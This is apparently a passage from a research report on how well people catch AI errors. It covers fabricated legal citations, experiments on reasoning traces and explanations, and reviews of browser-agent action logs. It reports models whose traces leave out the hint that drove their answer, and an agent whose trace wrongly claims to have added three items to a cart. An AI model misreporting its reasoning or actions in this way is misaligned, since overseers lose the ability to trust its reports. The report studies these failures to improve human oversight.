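### Invented citations in court

In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions on AI-fabricated material. *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put it at 2,334 by November 23, 2026.

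Hicks (2026) writes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of these decisions involve people who represent themselves and that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. The legal data company Vaquill AI (2026) downloaded the database in October and counted 587 US entries that involved a lawyer, of which only 116 recorded a professional sanction.

Each lawyer's entry is usually a case of over-reliance that really happened, with a client attached, which no experiment can offer. As a measure of how often lawyers accept wrong output, though, the total is nearly useless. It is roughly the product of three numbers:

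recorded cases = E × F × c

The number of recorded cases depends on how many AI outputs with invented citations reach lawyers, what share of them lawyers accept and file, and how often a court notices and writes about it. Even if courts caught every one, 800 cases could come from 1,000 such outputs of which lawyers filed 80%, or from 100,000 of which they filed 0.8%. Charlotin states that his database does not track all fake citations or all uses of AI in court filings.

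The same difficulty affects the recent trend. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, which would mean a lower E. Lawyers may also have become more careful, or judges may have tired of writing about the problem. The 712 cases known last December and the 1,390 from the four quarters add up to 2,102, which is 232 short of the current total, so Charlotin seems to have found many older decisions late. He will probably find more from this autumn too, and some of the decline may then disappear.

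Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, "all things considered", which seems fair given how many lawyers now use AI. But an invented case is about the easiest error for a lawyer to catch, because a search for the citation finds nothing. Hicks lists errors that are harder to catch. A real case may not support the point the brief cites it for, and a lawyer has to read the case to find out. A court may have since overturned the case, and to check that, the lawyer needs a citator, a service that tracks whether decisions are still good law. The brief may also concede a point the client needed, and only someone who knows the client's case will notice.

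The legal AI company Harvey found errors of these harder kinds when it tested AI-written briefs. According to Hicks, even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. The Brooklyn agent's mistake is also of this kind. All three of its decisions would pass a citation check, and if the lawyer relied on them and missed the deadline, the error would never appear in a database of hallucinations. As models invent fewer cases, court records will probably include a smaller share of the errors lawyers miss.

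### Lawyers in experiments

Schwarcz and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, ran a trial in which upper-level law students completed six legal tasks. The students were randomly assigned to use Vincent AI (a research tool that draws its answers from legal sources), OpenAI's o1-preview (an early reasoning model) or no AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work and made students more productive at most tasks. Work done with o1-preview contained some invented material. Students using Vincent AI produced about as much of it as students with no AI.

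The o1-preview result shows that people with legal training can let invented material through in work they know others will assess. However, the inventions left in a finished memo again show only E × F, not E or F separately. If a memo contains one false citation, the student may have missed the only one the model produced, or may have caught nine others. The Vincent AI result could likewise mean that the tool made few errors or that students removed most of them. The participants were also students, without a practising lawyer's experience or a licence to lose.

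The catch rate that Williams found missing from studies of legal AI is also missing here. Researchers could easily adapt the design that Qazi and colleagues used on physicians by giving practising lawyers a set of research memos, some sound and some with a planted error, and recording which ones they would sign. If the errors covered all of Hicks's types, the experiment would also show whether F rises as checking gets harder. It probably does, since confirming that a case exists takes a minute, while discovering that it does not help the client may take an afternoon.

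### Research analysts and other reviewers of evidence

An analyst's work with an agent is often like a literature review, in which the agent searches, selects and summarises, and the analyst puts her name to the result. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Usable Is Not Enough*, surveyed 63 users of CoSLR, a system that uses several AI agents to carry out a systematic review. Most were researchers or students, largely in software engineering. CoSLR stops for the user to approve the search strategy, the selection of papers and the final report, and does not continue past any of these three points without approval.

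After about 15 minutes with the system, participants rated its usability at 3.78 out of 5 on average. Their trust in AI-generated summaries without additional human checking averaged 3.02, the lowest of the positively worded items, though 35% rated it 4 or 5. People who expected the system to save them more time tended to report more of this trust (rank correlation 0.30). The association is modest, but it is worrying if the users most eager to save time are also the most willing to skip the checks.

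The survey measures only attitudes. Islam and colleagues did not plant errors in the reports or measure whether participants caught any, so we can't tell from a user's rating whether they read every source or just clicked through all three approvals. Participants also answered after a short trial of a research prototype, with nothing at stake. The experiment on varied explanations showed that even in better conditions, such answers only loosely predict behavior.

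The drone experiment by Nguyen and colleagues measured behaviour in a task close to a security analyst's. The group that saw only the system's verdicts had no special help in checking them, so its F of roughly 0.70 is the closest figure here for analysts, although the participants did not necessarily audit security alerts for a living.

A system like CoSLR could produce a firmer estimate of F with little extra work, because it already requires users to make a decision at each checkpoint. Researchers could insert a misreported finding into some of the draft reports and directly estimate F as the share of those drafts that users approve unchanged. Islam and colleagues propose treating the amount of verification required at a checkpoint as a design variable, and the same measurement would show whether requiring more verification helps users catch more errors or only takes them longer.

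## Reasoning traces and written explanations

An AI's answer often comes with text about how the model reached it. This text may be the reasoning trace, a condensed version of the trace, or an explanation that a model wrote afterwards. A reviewer can use it as a record of what produced the answer, an argument that the answer is right, or material for checking the answer. A sentence can be useful for one of these purposes and worthless for another.

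Suppose the Brooklyn agent writes that First Department decisions govern the claim because the contractor's office is in Manhattan. The sentence is a true record only if the office's location really was the agent's reason for searching that court's decisions. The legal argument is wrong, because a judge in Brooklyn follows the Second Department wherever the contractor has its office. The sentence is still excellent for checking the agent's work, even if the agent made up the reason afterward, because a lawyer who knows the rule will see the mistake at once. However, it may reassure a lawyer who doesn't know the rule.

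### Faithfulness

Faithfulness matters most to someone who reads the text as a record of what produced the answer. It is hard to measure because nobody can look up why a model gave an answer. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic addressed this problem in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* by supplying a reason themselves. They gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once plain and once with a hint at a particular answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint was very probably the cause, and a faithful trace would mention it.

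Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. The traces that left it out tended to be longer than the ones that mentioned it, so a detailed trace isn't necessarily a faithful one. Both models date from early 2025, and current ones may do better or worse. The models could also answer these questions by copying the hint. In a long calculation, a model may need the written steps to reach the answer, so its trace may be a better record.

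The researchers could spot the missing reason only because they had planted it. A lawyer reading a single trace can't spot an omission that way, but she can still ask whether the steps are sound and whether they help her tell a right answer from a wrong one.

### Five ways of presenting an answer

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied people who could follow a written argument but probably couldn't check the answer themselves. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave each of them eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a highly competitive entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. DeepSeek R1 had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents per correct judgement, plus a base payment of $3.

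The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the question and the answer. Another also saw R1's full reasoning trace, and a third saw a summary of that trace by a different model. The other two groups saw explanations that a model had written after the fact, either a one-sided argument that the answer was right or a two-sided argument for and against it.

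| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, seeing the reasoning trace raised people's acceptance of right answers by 14.6 percentage points and left their acceptance of wrong ones practically unchanged. Measured by d′, they told right answers from wrong ones at least as well as people who saw the two-sided explanation. For the trace, these figures don't support the abstract's conclusion that reasoning traces and after-the-fact explanations are "persuasive but not informative" and that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers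 from wrong ones. That description fits the one-sided explanation better, since it raised acceptance of wrong answers by 3.8 points, though it raised acceptance of right answers more.

Palod and colleagues also measure "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong. They write that traces and after-the-fact explanations increased false trust, but it was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw only the answer. It ranged from 40.9% to 43.9% in the other four groups.

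The trace made people more willing to accept answers in general. They accepted 64.5% of all answers with the trace, compared with 57.3% when they saw only the answer. They were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but still accepted just as many wrong answers, apparently because their greater willingness to accept any answer offset the improvement. With the two-sided explanation, overall acceptance stayed at 57.3%, and part of the improvement in telling right from wrong came from accepting fewer wrong answers. This was the only condition in which acceptance of wrong answers fell by more than a few points.

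None of these differences is certain, because each condition has only about 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong ones. Accepted errors fell by 7.3 points with the two-sided explanation, but the margin of error is about 14 points either way. The gap in d′ between the trace and the answer alone is 0.41, with a margin of about 0.5. Both margins would probably be wider if they accounted for each person making several judgements. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that a trace makes lay people worse at spotting errors, and only a hint that a two-sided explanation makes them better.

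The trace and the two-sided explanation also led to the same share of correct judgements, 60.4%, but only because half of the answers were wrong. Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time and people accept its answers at the same rates as in the experiment. In 1,000 answers, readers of the two-sided explanation would accept 47 wrong ones and reject 291 right ones, while readers of the trace would accept 54 wrong ones and reject 225 right ones. The two-sided explanation would then be the better choice only if accepting a wrong answer did more than about nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That could well be the case for a missed filing deadline, but is unlikely for a routine market summary.

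Participants' own ratings would have misled a product designer. They found the one-sided explanation helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, although a model had written it without reference to R1's reasoning. They found the actual trace helpful in only 56.5%. Participants accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they didn't, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (55.8%, compared with 66.7%). This may be partly because a confusing trace is a weak sign that the answer is wrong. The published rates imply that about 56% of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, compared with 45% of those with helpful ones.

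### Errors inside the reasoning

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, asked 800 online crowd workers to judge a model's reasoning, whereas Palod and colleagues asked people to judge answers. Each person saw one image with a short description of a social situation, the model's verdict on whether the conduct was morally acceptable, and a step-by-step explanation. The researchers checked that the original explanations were sound, then edited some to leave out an essential step, contradict an earlier statement or include an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, and rated from 1 to 7 their agreement with the verdict and their willingness to trust the system to make similar judgements.

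| Explanation | Participants who reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

The figure for sound explanations is a false-alarm rate. After accounting for it, participants' sensitivity (d′) to a missing step was about 0.75, half their sensitivity to a contradiction. Readers can find a contradiction in the text, but to notice a missing step they have to know that it should be there. Some participants may also have thought the missing step was too obvious to mention, rather than overlooked it through carelessness.

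People who noticed an error in flawed reasoning gave an average trust rating of 1.99, while those who missed it gave 3.12, close to the 3.23 for sound explanations. Park and colleagues also found that people missed the error and still reported high agreement or trust in 27.5% of cases with a missing step, about twice the rate for the other errors. Most of that difference arose because people overlooked missing steps more often. Among those who missed an error, between 39% and 47% reported high agreement or trust for each kind of error.

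Agreement and trust were strongly correlated (0.82), and people who agreed more with the verdict tended to report fewer errors. Agreement may have made them careless, but noticing an error could just as well have lowered their agreement. The verdicts were also moral judgements, so someone could reasonably accept one while rejecting the reasons for it. In law or medicine, a bad reason casts more doubt on the conclusion. Asking about errors may also have made participants look harder for them than they would in ordinary use.

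Confident wording, such as "without doubt", reduced the share of people who reported an error to 40.5%, compared with 47.0% for the original wording and 50.4% for hedged wording. Agreement and trust hardly changed. These shares appear to include responses to sound explanations, so part of the drop may reflect a general reluctance to report errors, whether or not the explanation contained one.

Missing steps are also common in practice. Park and colleagues found them in roughly 56% to 68% of explanations from six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When asked to check the edited explanations, the same models caught 30% to 68% of the missing steps and 70% to 94% of the contradictions. When the researchers told the checking model to look specifically for missing premises, it caught 90% of them but also flagged half of the sound explanations. A second model can therefore do some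 of the reading for a reviewer, but it tends to struggle with the same errors that she does.

### Radiologists and step-by-step explanations

Professionals can compare an explanation with the evidence and with what they already know. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short history and at least one CT or MRI image. The radiologists typed in their own diagnoses, and one group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output, which was either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a step-by-step explanation leading to a single diagnosis.

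The group with step-by-step explanations was the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points higher than the group given only a diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues think the written steps helped radiologists recognise and correct the model's errors, but the rates at which radiologists followed the model suggest a different explanation.

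| Format | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Model's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% | 75% |
| List of five, judged by the first | 75–88% | 63–80% | 65% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 91–94% | 30% | 80% |

The ranges cover cases where the model's explanation was right and cases where it was wrong. When radiologists saw step-by-step explanations, they followed right diagnoses somewhat more often than when they saw only a diagnosis, and wrong ones about as often. The explanations therefore seem to have made radiologists more willing to accept good advice but no better at rejecting bad advice.

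Part of the gain also came from the model, which got one more of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step. That case could account for up to about 4.6 of the 7.2 points. The step-by-step format still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for whether the model was right. But the advantage was no longer significant when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which the model was equally right or wrong in every format. In those cases, accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step explanations, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the bare diagnosis. Dropping the other cases also removed much of the room for the formats to differ.

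The list did worst when the model was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so physicians stop considering others. The list also lacked the explicit case against the first answer that made the two-sided explanation promising. However, the first diagnosis was wrong in seven cases with the list and in only four or five with the other formats, so the radiologists did not face the same errors in each format.

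A persuasive explanation can also make a wrong diagnosis more dangerous. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes an August 2026 study in which ten readers evaluated 100 chest-imaging cases with help from GPT-5 or GPT-4o. When explanations were better, readers had lower odds of rejecting a correct suggestion (an odds ratio of 0.79) and higher odds of accepting an incorrect one (1.71). If readers accepted 40% of wrong suggestions with weak explanations, an odds ratio of 1.71 would mean they accepted about 53% with better ones. In one case, four of five readers accepted a well-written justification for a wrong diagnosis, in which the model mistook a tumour of the lung lining for a synovial sarcoma. However, the researchers did not assign explanation quality at random. A model may write better justifications for mistakes that are plausible anyway,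 and readers might have accepted many of those without any explanation.

### Explanations that exposed a biased model

Before language models could write explanations, medical AI systems often explained a prediction by highlighting parts of an image. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether this protected clinicians from a faulty model. They showed 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of acute respiratory failure with chest X-rays, and asked how likely each of three causes was: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. An ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without highlighted images and by 4.4 points with them.

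The researchers also built models with a systematic bias. Predictions from these models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without highlighting on the images and by 9.1 points with it. The difference of 2.3 points could be chance (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), and even the upper bound is well short of the full loss. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the highlighting explicitly showed clinicians that the biased models relied on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

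When the model highlights a patch of bone, the clinician still has to work out which feature it used there and why that feature has no bearing on pneumonia. A sentence stating that the model had diagnosed pneumonia because of the patient's age would be easier to reject, although the trial did not test one. Highlighting adds little even when the model is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also had a map of the image regions behind the prediction. The increase from adding the map was not statistically significant.

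### Security alerts

Security analysts have to decide quickly whether an alert is a real attack, and a written reason can help them only if they can act on it. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four kinds of explanation in an experiment with 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a security background. Each participant judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each kind of explanation.

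| Explanation | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display of the AI's confidence | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 |
| Two or three sentences of reasons | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 |
| "What would change the verdict" | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 |
| Confidence display with optional reasons | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 |

In a "what would change the verdict" explanation, an analyst might read that the alert would have had a lower priority if the sender's address were not on a list of known threats. The analyst can then check whether the address is on the list by mistake, in which case the verdict loses its support. Participants did better with these explanations than with short written reasons, but took longer and found the work harder. They did about as well with the last format, which let them open the reasons when they wanted.

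The experiment had no condition without explanations, so it cannot show whether any of the four kinds was better than none. Rajhans also did not separate alerts the AI judged correctly from those it misjudged, so H and F are unknown. She writes that novices were too quick to trust the written reasons while professionals preferred more structured explanations, but she gives no separate results for the two groups. Each person saw only four alerts with each kind of explanation, so separate results would have been unreliable.

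The drone experiment by Nguyen and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of prose. Its dashboard and chatbot drew on the same analyses, including which features had contributed most to an alert and what would have changed the verdict. Dashboard users inspected the values in charts themselves, while chatbot users asked questions and a language model ran the relevant analysis and summarised the result in text. The researchers included alerts that the system got wrong with high confidence, so that participants could not rely on its confidence score alone.

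Chatbot users rated their understanding of the system slightly higher than dashboard users did (3.78 against 3.68), yet when the system was wrong, they abandoned correct first judgements more often. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that a coherent story made it easier to accept the advice without checking the underlying values. Their statistical tests compare all three groups at once, so they do not show that chatbot users did worse than dashboard users. The participants may not have been working drone operators or analysts.

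### Why expertise may change the effect

The largest of the experiments that compare lay people with professionals is about skin disease. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 lay people to tell melanomas from harmless moles with help from an AI that was right on ten of every 12 images. When the AI was right, its prediction alone raised their accuracy by 8.6 percentage points, and a prediction with a language model's explanation raised it by 13.4. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 14.6 points with the prediction alone and by 21.1 with the explanation. So the written explanation mainly made lay people more likely to follow the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

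Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming the skin disease in a photograph. The AI's wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whatever the explanation. The physicians improved most with the prediction alone and 8.1 points less when it came with a language model's explanation, though that difference could be chance. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu explains that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against her training, while a lay person may use the explanation to form an opinion.

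That account is plausible, but the physicians' results are weak evidence for it. Without AI, they named the right disease first in only 11.5% of cases. A physician who would have been wrong anyway loses no accuracy by copying a wrong suggestion, so steady accuracy doesn't show that physicians rejected wrong suggestions. The comparison with 320 medical students has a similar flaw. Xu and colleagues counted people as deferential if they were never right when the AI was wrong, and found more of them among the students. But a student who ignored the AI and didn't know the disease would also count as deferential.

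The chest-imaging study is better evidence because it measured whether readers accepted wrong suggestions. AuntMinnie reports that readers with more expertise had about half the odds of accepting one (an odds ratio of 0.54). The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which used no written explanations, found a similar advantage for very experienced radiologists. But expertise doesn't remove the problem. The radiologists in Spitzer's experiment averaged 13.6 years of medical experience, yet they followed at least a quarter of the wrong diagnoses in every format, and well over half with the list of five.

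Whether a trace helps probably depends on how much the reader knows about the particular question. In the experiment with science problems, participants said before each one whether they knew the answer. Those who did judged 80.0% of answers correctly when they saw only the answer, and 63.6% when they also saw the trace. Those who could not solve the problem judged 46.7% correctly with the answer alone and 58.9% with the trace. The subgroups are small, and the people who felt sure of an answer may have differed between conditions. But the pattern is consistent with explanations helping people who have no other way to judge an answer and distracting people who can check it themselves.

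A professional who delegates work to an agent may be in either position. The Brooklyn lawyer may know construction law well but not know how the departments of the Appellate Division differ on limitation periods, which could be why she asked the agent. On that question, a missing step is as hard for her as for a lay person. Unlike the participants in the science experiment, though, she has a way to check. If the agent writes that it relied on First Department decisions because of the contractor's address, she can look up which court's rulings bind a judge in Brooklyn. If it writes only that New York courts apply a six-year period, the conclusion is all she can look up.

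## Action traces and tool-call logs

The Brooklyn lawyer can check a reason only if the agent states it. An action trace or tool-call log lists what the agent did, so it could expose a choice the agent never explained. Before language-model agents existed, human-factors researchers tested displays of an agent's plans and reasons on people supervising robots and drones, and found that the displays mostly helped. Studies of newer agents suggest that people like to see the steps but often approve a wrong result because the steps look sensible.

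### Plans, reasons and predictions

In 2014, Chen and colleagues proposed a model of what an agent should show the person who supervises it. They drew on research into situation awareness, which divides a person's grasp of events into noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review by the model's developers, describes a level of information for each:

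- level 1: the agent's current state, goals and plan;
- level 2: its reasoning, including the constraints it considered;
- level 3: the outcomes it predicts, with their likelihood and uncertainty.

For the Brooklyn lawyer, level 1 would include the search of First Department decisions, and level 2 would give the contractor's address as the reason for that search. Level 3 might be a warning that the client's two remaining years depend on which department's rulings apply.

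*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested the model on college students directing a team of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a plan and a second choice. Participants completed eight missions with level 1 alone, eight with levels 1 and 2, and eight with all three. In three of every eight missions, outside information, such as an intelligence report or the commander's intentions, made the agent's recommendation wrong. As the display gave participants more information, they performed better and trusted the agent more, without taking longer or having a higher workload. They were best at following right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones when they had all three levels.

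Transparency had a good chance of working in this experiment because the agent's mistakes concerned facts from outside its own planning. A participant who knew those facts could see that they were missing from the agent's reasons. The Brooklyn lawyer could do the same only if she already knew that Second Department rulings bind her judge.

More information did not always help in the review's other experiments. When Stowers and colleagues repeated the vehicle experiment with a redesigned display, participants again did best with the most information, but took longer. In another experiment, people monitored a robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. They understood its behaviour better when they could see its predictions, but also seeing its uncertainty did not help further.

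In an experiment with a convoy of robotic vehicles, adding the age of the information to a short explanation undid the explanation's benefit. Software recommended route changes and gave either no reason, a short reason such as "Dense fog ahead", or the same reason with the age of the information, "Dense fog ahead, 1 hour". Participants who saw the short reason chose better routes and were less complacent than those who saw none. Those who also saw the age were about as complacent as those who saw no reason, and trusted the software more than those who saw only the short reason. The review suggests that the time was ambiguous and hard to interpret. In a second experiment, participants also had information about both routes, and the reasons no longer clearly helped. They seemed to worsen the performance of people prone to complacency.

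The model's developers wrote the review, so it is not independent. The displays were also short, and the experimenters chose their contents. A browser agent's trace, by contrast, may run to dozens of steps, many with the agent's own comments.

### A browser agent on three errands

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system whose agent uses a web browser and runs code. Its action trace shows the plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents. They were not reviewing work from their own profession.

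In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time and could step in at any time. Among the attempts that finished, one of nine went wrong at putting a pizza in an online shopping cart, and five of ten went wrong at listing a website's tuna appetisers. Ten of 12 attempts were wrong on the hardest task, which was to calculate how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they visited four times a year.

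The usual reason was that the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, which happened in six attempts. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents can get a different price. Only two participants noticed that assumption, one because the system asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

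In the failed pizza order, the participant read in the trace that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two. The sentence in the trace was the agent's description of its action, and only the shopping website could show whether the action had worked. Another participant noticed that the agent had taken its aquarium prices from an unofficial website but trusted the result anyway.

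These error rates describe the person and the agent together. Nobody did the tasks without a trace, so the study cannot show whether the trace helped. Participants missed several consequential errors even though they could see the full trace, but they were handling three tasks at once. They also found the trace long and repetitive, especially when they came back to a task after looking away.

### How a reasonable process hides an error

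For the second study, the researchers condensed the trace in three ways. A flowchart showed the main actions in order. A short text justified the answer, with links to annotated screenshots. The third display listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, followed by the agent's assumptions, and left out the process. With each display, participants judged three finished answers, two of which were wrong. The full trace was always available beside the display.

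| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of steps | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Text with citations | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

People using the flowchart missed about three in five wrong answers. The ranking of the displays is tentative, however. Each percentage for wrong answers comes from 23 judgements, so the 26-point gap between the flowchart and the list has a margin of error of about 28 points. Each display also had its own tasks, and those shown with the list may have been easier to judge. With the list, participants spent over two minutes longer on each answer and opened the full trace more often, so extra effort could explain part of its advantage. Eight of the 12 participants had also taken part in the first study.

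When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the process had seemed reasonable. One believed the result because "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Others pointed to the supporting evidence on the screen, although they had not always opened every screenshot.

The aquarium task shows why this reasoning fails. A sensible flowchart for it would have the agent find the day prices and the pass prices, multiply the day prices by four visits, and compare the results. The flowchart looks the same whether the agent found the child's price or guessed it, because the error occurs within a single step. A reasonable plan is therefore almost as common with wrong answers as with right ones, and seeing one should barely change a reviewer's opinion of the answer. It changed participants' opinions a good deal, perhaps because they compared the agent's steps with what they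 would have done themselves. One participant said that a path different from their own was a signal to double-check. An agent that plans well but makes mistakes carrying out the plan will rarely give reviewers that signal.

A list of steps can still show that one is missing. One participant correctly rejected an answer because the agent had never checked whether a review's author had a child, as the task required. But when the process was removed altogether, some participants found the list of requirements disconnected and went back to the full trace to understand what had happened.

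Participants particularly liked the stated assumptions, and two used them to find errors. They also wanted to know what information the agent had looked for and not found, and which other sources it could have used. For the Brooklyn lawyer, the most useful line would be "Assumes that First Department decisions govern this claim". But the researchers wrote these lists by hand, and an agent producing its own might not identify its choice of court as an assumption.

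### Faster checking, with the same errors missed

The third study combined the requirements, the assumptions and the full trace in one interface. Clicking on a requirement took the reader to the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers from an agent running on GPT-5, four with this interface and four with the original trace. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published average accuracy and confidence figures, from which we can calculate how many answers of each kind participants accepted.

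| | Original trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but participants caught the same number of errors as before. The gain came entirely from their accepting two more correct answers. The difference in accuracy was 0.18 standard deviations (Hedges' g), with a confidence interval from −0.52 to 0.94. Participants who caught an error did so faster with the new interface (g = −0.65, interval −1.54 to 0.12), though the time saved across all answers was smaller (g = −0.29).

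The change in people's confidence when they missed errors is more worrying. With the original trace, people who accepted a wrong answer were about 1.4 points less confident on the seven-point scale than people who accepted a right one. A professional with such doubts might ask a colleague or run another search. With the new interface, that gap disappeared because people were more confident in the wrong answers they accepted (g = 0.85, interval 0.01 to 1.88). There were only 11 missed errors with each interface, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

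The green ticks may have caused this. As in the second study, the researchers ticked a requirement even when the agent had wrongly claimed in its trace to have met it. This is probably realistic, since software that built such a checklist might well rely on the same trace. An unsupported claim deep in a long trace then appears as a conspicuous tick in a short list. One participant said the tick made the system seem completely confident.

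Participants also tended to check the easy things, such as arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. Many used the browser to redo the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the two interfaces. As in the earlier studies, everyone had some form of trace, so none of the three studies shows how people would have done if they had seen only the answer.

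### Physicians who preferred the agent's trace

The verapamil case at the start of this report is one of 315 that Yan and colleagues used to study physicians' trust. The cases came from examinations, textbooks and similar sources, and each included at least one image. Three US physicians compared traces from OpenAI's o3 model with its tools switched on and off. They preferred the tool-using trace in 84% of all cases and 90% of those about treatment. They separately ranked the final answers of both versions and of GPT-4o, an older model that answered directly, by how willing they would be to adopt them.

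A language model scored an answer as right if it contained the reference answer. The published figures imply the following:

| Version of o3 | Right answers ranked first | Wrong answers ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| With tools | 105 of 110 | 49 of 205 |
| Without tools | 33 of 70 | 67 of 245 |

If ranking an answer first meant accepting it, H would be 0.95 and F 0.24 for the version with tools, and H would be 0.47 and F 0.27 for the version without them. Physicians would then seem to be far better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the agent used tools. Yan and colleagues similarly conclude that the agent reduced both over-reliance and the rejection of right answers.

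The ranking cannot support that conclusion, because physicians had to rank exactly one of the three answers first in every case. Two correct answers would count as distrusted whenever all three were correct, and one wrong answer would count as over-reliance whenever all three were wrong, even if the physician would not have used any of them. The 37 correct answers produced without tools that were not ranked first may have been ranked below equally correct answers from the version with tools.

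The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of seeing the trace, because the two versions gave different answers. The version with tools was right in 35% of cases and the version without them in 22%, so physicians may have ranked its answers higher because the medical content was better. To find out what the trace adds, researchers would have to keep the answer the same, show the trace to half of the physicians, and ask all of them whether they would act on the answer. Those decisions would give H and F with and without the trace.

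The data allow a rough test of whether a good-looking trace indicates a right answer. Physicians did not prefer the tool-using trace in 50 cases, and they ranked its answer first in only one of those. Only five right answers missed first place overall, so at most six of these 50 traces led to a right answer. Therefore, at least 155 of the 265 traces that physicians preferred, or 58%, led to a wrong answer.

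Physicians therefore preferred the trace only 1.2 to 1.3 times as often when the answer was right as when it was wrong, so their preference is weak evidence of a right answer, much like the "logical" steps in the browser study. Rejection was stronger evidence of a wrong answer, because it was at least 3.9 times as common with wrong answers as with right ones, but physicians rejected the trace in fewer than a quarter of the cases where the answer was wrong. Some of the value of rejection as evidence may also come from physicians who recognised a bad answer and then marked down the reasoning behind it.

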